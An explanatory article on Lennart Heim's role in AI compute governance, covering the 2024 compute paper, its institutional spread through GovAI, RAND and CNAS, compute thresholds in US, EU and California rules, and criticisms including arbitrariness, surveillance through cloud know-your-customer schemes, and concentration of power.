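# Lennart Heim's influence on compute governance and the main criticisms of it

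## What did Heim argue, and how did it spread through GovAI, RAND and CNAS?

Lennart Heim is a researcher on AI policy and semiconductors. He argues that governments can steer the development of advanced AI through the computing power it depends on, because that power comes from physical chips that are hard to hide and very few companies can make. Researchers call the computing power used to train or run AI systems *compute*, and also use the word for the chips that supply it. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute.

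Governments already regulate compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and both American and European rules have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Heim has written about all of these measures, but it is harder to establish whether he shaped them. Critics object that the compute limits are arbitrary, that monitoring chips amounts to surveillance, that control over compute concentrates power, and that chip restrictions backfire abroad. Many of them criticize compute governance in general and do not mention Heim.

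Heim studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich and co-founded Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that collects data on trends in AI. He then led compute work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization with roots in Oxford, according to Lawfare's author page, *Lennart Heim*. Just Security's author page, also titled *Lennart Heim*, says he led compute research in a technology center at RAND, a large American policy research institute. He was at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's interview with him, *Forecasting Like a Pro*. Since then he has worked independently in Washington.

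### The argument of the 2024 paper

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case at greatest length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors came from universities, nonprofits and OpenAI. They start from the three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and ask which of them a government could control.

Heim and his coauthors first argue that compute matters enough to justify governing it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, and *inference compute* is what the model uses afterward, whenever someone runs it. Over 13 years, the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. Better chips explain little of this growth.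 The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of between 40 and 90 over the same period. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more and linking more chips together. They had good reason to, because performance on the training objective (for a language model, predicting the next word) improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Heim and his coauthors concede that scaling laws forecast this general measure better than they forecast any particular skill.

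Compute's importance alone would not make it a good way to govern AI. Talent is important too, but no government can measure it. The second step of the argument is therefore that governing compute is feasible, because of four properties that compute has.

Compute is *detectable* because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers that use a lot of power. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

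Compute is *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can shut other people out, most simply by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. By contrast, once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The paper's example is the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips, and chips have known speeds. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second can perform about 8.6 × 10^21 in 100 days, and 20,000 such chips could perform 1.7 × 10^26 if none were ever idle. An inspector who knows the size of a cluster can therefore calculate the most computation its owner could have used for training there in a given time.

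Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. When the paper came out, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. So a rule that applies to a few companies can affect most of the world's supply.

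Sastry and colleagues rated each input on these properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

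These ratings are judgments, and the paper qualifies the first row. An inspector who finds a data center still doesn't know what runs inside it, and most large data centers hold general-purpose machines. A determined state could build underground, though at a higher cost. Detection becomes even harder if developers learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites.

Most product regulation targets the sale or harmful use of finished goods, but Heim and his co-authors give two reasons for governments to look at how AI is made. First, running a single copy of a model takes little compute, so regulators cannot hope to find every copy, especially a stolen one. Second, some harms spread far beyond the place where someone runs the model, as would happen if a user obtained the design of a new pathogen and passed it on. Training happens in far fewer places than use does. Heim and his co-authors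 cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, since it covers precursor chemicals as well as weapons.

If all of this holds, governments can use compute for three purposes. The first is *visibility*, or knowing who is building what. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a GovAI summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that data center operators can already see which chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic. A cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, while a cluster that is training a model typically reads data held on site. An operator could spot a very large training run this way and report it. The second purpose is *allocation*. The American and British governments, for instance, have set up public computing resources for AI researchers who cannot match industry spending. The third is *enforcement*, for which the examples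 are more speculative. One is a chip that nobody made when the paper appeared. It would connect at high speed to only a small number of other chips, which would make it hard to use for training a *frontier model*, meaning a model at or near the highest capability available.

Heim and colleagues concede two limits to governing AI through compute. First, as algorithms improve, developers need less and less compute to reach any given capability, so a dangerous capability that once required a huge cluster will eventually need only a small one. They reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling continues to improve performance. That reply addresses worries about developers at the frontier, but it is much weaker against the worry that a fixed capability will spread. Second, some powerful systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold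 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Rules strict enough to catch a dangerous system of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also write that "some things are better ungoverned," and do not think governments should use compute to control AI wherever they can.

### Heim's share of the credit

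Most of these ideas predate 2024. In their first footnote, Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, who wrote about computing power and the social impact of AI in 2018, as one of the first to see that compute matters for governance. Also in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute," which measured how fast the largest training runs were growing. In separate 2020 publications from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why specialized AI chips matter to governments, and Ben Buchanan named data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad," a term Sastry and colleagues borrow. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, in which chips would keep records for inspectors to check.

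An article on compute-based regulation in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, instead traces the idea to governments, which wanted to secure their supply chains and set workable thresholds for companies. The dates partly support this account. The US imposed broad chip controls on China in October 2022, 16 months before the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which presents those controls as compute governance already under way. But the article also mentions others who had "argued recently in Lawfare" that compute is a powerful tool. This most likely refers to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a short version of the argument for policy readers. Whatever first motivated governments, people writing about the subject by then were probably encountering Heim's version of the idea.

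So Heim did not originate the idea. He has a better claim to having systematized it, but he shares that credit with his co-authors. The paper lists its authors in roughly descending order of contribution, and he comes second, after Girish Sastry of OpenAI. The authors also note that they differ considerably over which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable, so the list doesn't reliably show which ones Heim favors.

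Heim's contribution is clearest in the data the argument relies on. He helped Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch build the dataset behind the six-month doubling. The slower improvement in chips per dollar comes from work by Marius Hobbhahn, Heim and a third author, and the count of very large data centers comes from Konstantin Pilz and Heim. Hwang and CSET had already said that compute mattered. Heim and his co-authors added figures that officials need to write rules, including how much compute there was, how fast it was growing and how many buildings held it.

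Heim describes explaining the numbers to officials as a job in itself. In his interview with RAND, he said the time to alert policymakers is when a trend is exponential, and that he had seen signs of compute's growing importance before Nvidia's share price reflected it.

### From GovAI to RAND and CNAS

At GovAI, Heim advanced his ideas through papers and submissions to governments. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists papers on compute thresholds, on cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators, and on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require those providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. It also lists responses to official consultations in Washington and London. These responses gave him a channel to officials, but they don't show that the officials listened. GovAI sent evidence to the British government's Future of Compute Review, then complained of a "significant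 missed opportunity" because the published review did not address how to ensure that people use compute responsibly. The OECD's *Lennart Heim* records that he also joined an expert group on compute and climate at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

RAND gave compute governance a larger institutional base. Heim led a compute team there and taught AI governance at RAND's graduate school. GovAI had mostly treated compute as a tool for safety, but at RAND Heim also applied his expertise to national advantage, and his publications turned toward competition with China. One analyzed the AI Diffusion Framework, a US plan for rationing chip exports around the world, and another examined what advantage the US would still have once Chinese models caught up.

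Several people brought compute governance to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, and not all of them got it from Heim. Tim Fist, who had worked at the AI hardware company Fathom Radiant, seems to have come to the subject independently. SEMI's *Tim F*, a speaker biography for a 2023 semiconductor conference, lists Fist as a CNAS fellow specializing in the use of computing hardware to govern AI. That same year, he, Heim and Jordan Schneider wrote about a loophole in the chip export controls.

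Janet Egan's career better fits the idea that Heim's framing spread through his collaborators. A former official in the Australian prime minister's department, she wrote with Heim on KYC rules in 2023. She was still at the Harvard Kennedy School when the big paper, which she co-authored, came out in February 2024. She then became a senior fellow at CNAS, where her biography, *Janet Egan*, describes an interest in "how compute can be leveraged" to govern advanced AI. Heim's author pages at Lawfare and Just Security use the same phrase. The match is a minor detail, but it is what one would expect if she had brought this way of framing the subject with her to CNAS.

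CNAS later published Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* and a working paper by Fist and two co-authors on securing the AI chip supply chain. It also posted the opening of Heim's Lawfare article as *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). That post is limited evidence of CNAS's own views, because think tanks routinely post what their affiliates write, and the program's roster, CNAS's *Technology & National Security*, lists Heim's co-author Markus Anderljung as an adjunct fellow. By late 2026 the roster also listed Egan, Fist and Schneider as adjuncts, though Fist was by then working mainly at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, according to IFP's *Tim Fist*.

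In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim told a conference on technical AI policy that the subject had been niche when he started four or five years earlier, and he estimated that 200 or 300 people were now in the room. He also complained that too few of them understood the technical fundamentals.

### The network and its money

The overlap of names raises the suspicion that a small group with the same backers promoted the idea among themselves and then to the government. Politico made the best-known version of this charge in 2023. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing one of its reports for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.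 It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophe from AI.

A second Politico report, in December 2023, covered RAND's influence on President Biden's executive order on AI, which used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, had worked together in the Biden White House before they joined RAND. Matheny also sat on the trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, one of the companies the order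 would cover.

How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order, and that a spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported that RAND provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on reporting requirements. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from testimony that Alstott gave to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. This overlap suggests that the White House took Alstott's advice, but it may already have held the same ideas. Cruz also accused the administration of planning to use AI rules to police speech, which Alstott's testimony does not support.

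The same network has critics on the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses effective altruist think tanks of using their White House access to push a hawkish line on China and to present AI as an arms race.

Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND center on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat in reply that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. He also said that RAND routinely advises policymakers: "It is literally what we do." His first point explains much of the overlap in personnel, but the second doesn't address the critics' objection to who pays for the advice.

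This reporting is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but it provides no evidence that Heim did. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and Heim started at RAND the following January, after Politico had published both reports. VentureBeat's account names five people at RAND, but not Heim. He could have influenced the order by another route, since he and Egan had already published their KYC proposal and the order contained a KYC rule for foreign customers.

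Open Philanthropy's money affected how the idea found its audience, and the funding began before Heim had one. CSET, where Khan, Mann and Buchanan published, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought Buchanan into the White House, and Buchanan went on to help design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after Heim arrived there. Its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) describes a further $2.5 million to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which he put toward a training program and a research fund.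 The Examiner, though critical of the arrangement, acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. On that reading, Open Philanthropy helped decide how many people in Washington were paid to argue for compute governance, but did not persuade them of it.

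## Did Heim shape the compute thresholds in law, and are they arbitrary?

President Biden's executive order, on which RAND had advised, included a reporting rule that relied on a *compute threshold*, meaning an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union and California later wrote thresholds into statute. The table lists the duties as described in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) and an analysis by the California State Assembly.

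| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | The developer must notify the government, report how it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | In force, with duties applying since August 2025 |
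| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force |

The executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which addressed the worry that some dangerous systems are small. The AI Diffusion Framework's controls on exporting model weights also started at 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

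### Heim's part in each law

No direct evidence connects Heim to the choice of 10^26 in the executive order. The figure had appeared as an example a few months earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper led by his GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung, but Heim did not co-write it. In 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler, also at GovAI, reviewed the literature and found only four papers that both discussed governing AI through compute and suggested training compute thresholds. Heim had co-written three of them. Two of those came out after the order, too late to have influenced that first threshold, and the third, the KYC proposal with Egan, came out the same month.

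The timing is similar in Europe. EU negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, and Heim and Koessler wrote about its threshold as an existing one. They concluded that both the American and European rules mostly matched their recommendations, which gave officials a reasoned defense of decisions they had already made.

Heim's firmest link to any of these laws came afterward, when the Commission was working out how to apply the threshold. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who also commented on the Commission's guidelines for developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) was one of the resulting studies. Heim was the third of its four authors, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch was the fourth. Its disclaimers say that it does not represent the Commission's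 position and that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Its most prominent recommendation was to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. Heim thus had formal access to the people applying the law, but they have not adopted this recommendation, and the figure in the Act is still 10^25.

Heim's connection to California's compute threshold is indirect at best. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the bill's transparency rules to a working group of AI experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. The 10^26 figure matches the one in Biden's order, and Wiener had already used it in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

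The laws also depart from Heim's early advice about what to count. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted regulators to count only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They argued that later stages such as fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that developers repeat them too often to keep measuring. The EU act's explanatory text mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Heim's view later moved in the same direction as the laws.

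### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risk, and they do not claim that danger begins at any particular number. They argue that every better measure is available too late or costs too much. Tests of a model's capabilities reveal more about risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users also matters, but nobody knows it before release. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers.

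They conclude from this that a threshold should be an "initial filter." A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

The estimate itself takes one line of arithmetic. Training a standard language model requires roughly

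training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a real model of nearly this size, used about 3.8 × 10^25.

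An inspector can check the answer by counting chips and running time. This training run would occupy 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for almost 12 weeks at full speed, and longer in practice. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. A difference of that size could determine whether a model close to a threshold counts as above it, but it is much smaller than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

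The numbers are arbitrary in that nobody has shown that risk jumps at 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler acknowledge "high uncertainty" about the risk at a given amount of compute, and say that a threshold may catch too much if it is low or too little if it is high. But lawmakers did not pick the numbers at random. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture models as capable as the best available when it drafted the law. The figure was a reasonable marker of the frontier in 2023, and most of the serious objections concern what has happened since.

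### What improving algorithms do to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given capability needs about a sixth as much compute each year. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, just enough to reach California's threshold. After one year it needs about 1.7 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's. After two years it needs 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both. At that rate, a capability falls from the higher threshold to the lower one in about 15 months. If the compute required instead halves every eight months, as an earlier estimate suggested, it would take a little over two years.

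Heim had worked on this problem before he defended thresholds. In "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities," Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown separate two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford any given capability (the *access effect*), and every developer gets more from the compute it already has (the *performance effect*). If one company can use 10^26 FLOP and another 10^25, a sixfold improvement in efficiency helps both, but the first still has ten times as much compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to use the largest developers' lead to learn about new dangers and prepare defenses before smaller developers catch up.

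The argument holds only if the largest developers keep spending their extra compute on larger training runs and smaller rivals learn new methods at about the same time. It also does not help a government worried about a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen. That government would have to lower the threshold every year and would soon be regulating universities and small firms.

### Other objections to the thresholds

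Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well enough to serve even as a filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones, and to techniques that use little compute to improve a model after pre-training. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and the lab made the same argument to policymakers. She was also one of the many people who co-wrote the 2023 paper that had suggested the 10^26 threshold.

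Heim and Koessler replied to her by name, writing that her paper raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds. They also wrote that it misdescribed the laws, which mostly use thresholds to decide who gets further scrutiny. Yet their own evidence supports part of her objection. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained just under the EU threshold could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

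Treating the threshold as a filter answers the objection that it catches harmless models, because the next stage of review can clear them. But dangerous models below the threshold still escape review unless the law has another way to reach them. The EU act does, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk regardless of its compute. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, as the National Law Review explains, so Hooker's objection has more force there. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure.

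The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Models give better answers when they use more inference compute, for example by reasoning at length before they reply. A model below the threshold might therefore match one above it if its user pays for enough inference. Developers can also run a model many times during training and train it on its own best outputs, and a regulator who counts only pre-training compute would miss the compute this uses.

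Erben and colleagues answer the second part of Ord's argument. They would count any computation that directly updates the final model or that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the games would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. However, they would exclude computation used to make data that other developers could reuse. A company could therefore use a large model to write a reusable dataset and train a smaller model on it, without adding the computation used to write the dataset to the smaller model's total.

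They have no comparable fix for inference compute spent after release, and they list the blurring of training and deployment among the limitations of thresholds. Their best answer is that a model still seems to need substantial pre-training before longer reasoning helps it across many kinds of task. That makes training compute a minimum requirement for advanced capability, but a poor guide to how capable a model can become when a user gives it more inference compute.

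A fixed threshold may also become too broad. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would capture a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold of this kind, along with reviews twice a year. Both papers give reasons against leaving a fixed number in a statute for years.

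In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, rather than on the models they train. They gave $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. They argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models. A company's spending also doesn't change each time its engineers find a more efficient way to train models.

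Heim and Koessler share one of their aims, since they value compute partly because it singles out the richest developers. But a spending threshold is no less arbitrary than a compute threshold, and it could miss a small company that trains a powerful model cheaply. SB 53 uses compute to identify frontier developers and then, according to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*, uses revenue to single out the "well-resourced" ones. The revenue test only narrows the group, so a rich company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations has no obligations under the law.

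### Heim's revised position, and Anthropic's figures

By 2025 Heim and his co-authors were defending thresholds on narrower grounds. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, they acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mostly to improve its reasoning. The authors write that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. Specialized fine-tuning also raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the original training compute.

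They concluded that regulators should count post-training compute by default, which reversed the advice Heim had given with Koessler. They also concluded that regulators should stop trying to follow a fixed level of capability and use thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They therefore recommended a threshold of 10^26 in Europe. The existing threshold would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and the regulator had limited staff to examine them.

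The recommendation depends on the most advanced models using more than 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Broadening the definition of training compute to include post-training would not solve the problem, because the figure already includes it. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted this in *backslashN's Shortform*, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most". Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some of the models that Heim and his co-authors wanted it to catch.

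McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, discussed the consequences for regulation the same day. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure deserves some weight because a company has little obvious reason to invent a fact that would bring more of its own models under regulation.

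Heim and his co-authors wanted Europe to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, and a year later Anthropic wanted California to lower its own. They were partly addressing different problems, since Heim and his co-authors worried about a regulator with too many models to examine, and Anthropic about strong models that escape examination. But for the study's own goal of catching the most advanced models, Europe's 10^25 threshold now looks better than the proposed 10^26.

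The study's suggestion of a moving threshold is easier to defend. If the largest training run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times lower would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP and could cover many of the models that California's threshold misses. But a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run to set the threshold, and AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. As a check on cheating, the study also proposed investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That test would flag efficient developers as well as dishonest ones, so a regulator could use it only to decide which developers to question.

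Kaplan was writing about another possible measure, *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the problem shown by Anthropic's figures. But it does not capture what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, and before training, a developer can only forecast it. Heim and Koessler had anticipated this sort of trade-off when they wrote that regulators should combine compute with other measures as compute becomes a worse proxy for risk.

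California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which uses the 10^26 threshold, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The decision may soon matter more, because *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order the shutdown of dangerous models.

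## Would monitoring compute bring surveillance and concentrate power?

Compute thresholds depend on developers to report their own training runs honestly. As an independent check, Heim and several co-authors proposed that the cloud companies that rent out chips identify their largest customers and, in time, confirm what those customers are doing. Critics worry that such monitoring could spread from a few AI companies to ordinary computer users, and that it could let governments and the largest technology companies decide who gets to build advanced AI.

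### What cloud companies would record

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their clients. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies do the same for any customer whose total use passed a compute threshold. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A cloud company can calculate each customer's total from its billing records. With warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, it would know when a customer was getting close.

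The scheme would cover few customers but require detailed information about them. A company renting that much compute might have to name its directors and board members, provide the home addresses, nationalities and government ID numbers of its key staff and ultimate owners, and say in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The cloud company would report "high-risk" customers to the government. Possible warning signs included internet addresses in a "country of concern" and managers affiliated with that country's research institutions. Cloud companies would therefore judge customers partly by their foreign ties, even without looking at anyone's data.

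Egan and Heim did not want cloud companies to inspect what their customers run. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a podcast interview by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Heim said that a provider sees only "how many chips for how many hours." Customers rely on this. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, which runs a competing streaming service, because Amazon cannot see what Netflix does with those computers.

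The following year, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, concluded that providers could learn more than that without reading a customer's code. They interviewed six providers and reviewed the privacy policies of several:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer is |
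| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training or everyday use of a model |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of both |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | What the customer is actually building |

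Software can learn to recognize a type of job from these technical records. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. But commercial data centers are more varied, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs and ten of them are training runs that the law covers. A 5 percent error rate would produce about 50 false reports and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing, and that providers investigate further when the software is unsure.

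Heim and colleagues also considered having providers enforce the rules. A provider could refuse to rent out enough chips for a very large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government, and could cut off customers that broke the rules. In a more ambitious version, providers would refuse to run any model that lacked official approval, but they could not currently do this without seeing the customer's code.

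### The Commerce Department's KYC rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. According to the National Law Review, the rule would make American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those known to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also bar certain foreigners from American cloud services.

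Heim can claim little credit for inspiring the proposed rule. Its text (Justia, 2024) draws on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to combat foreign hackers, and it called for identity checks more than two years before Egan and Heim's paper. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training. Egan and Heim acknowledge that Microsoft proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for advanced AI before they did.

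The proposed rule was also broader than Heim and colleagues wanted, because it covered every foreign customer, however little compute they rented. Heim and colleagues declined to defend this part. They pointed to criticism from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee had said that such checks would do little against cyberattacks while raising privacy problems and hurting American providers. Heim and colleagues also warned in a footnote that some of the proposed measures might violate confidentiality. But they wanted to go further than Commerce by extending the checks on very large users to American companies.

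Cloud companies also resisted being asked to investigate their customers. The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would protect customers' privacy but remove the independent check that Heim hoped providers would offer.

Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* still listed it as "processing consultation." When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, which an earlier Trump order had called for.

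KYC requirements have since returned through export policy. The Trump administration has attached KYC conditions to individual chip deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip sales to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users.

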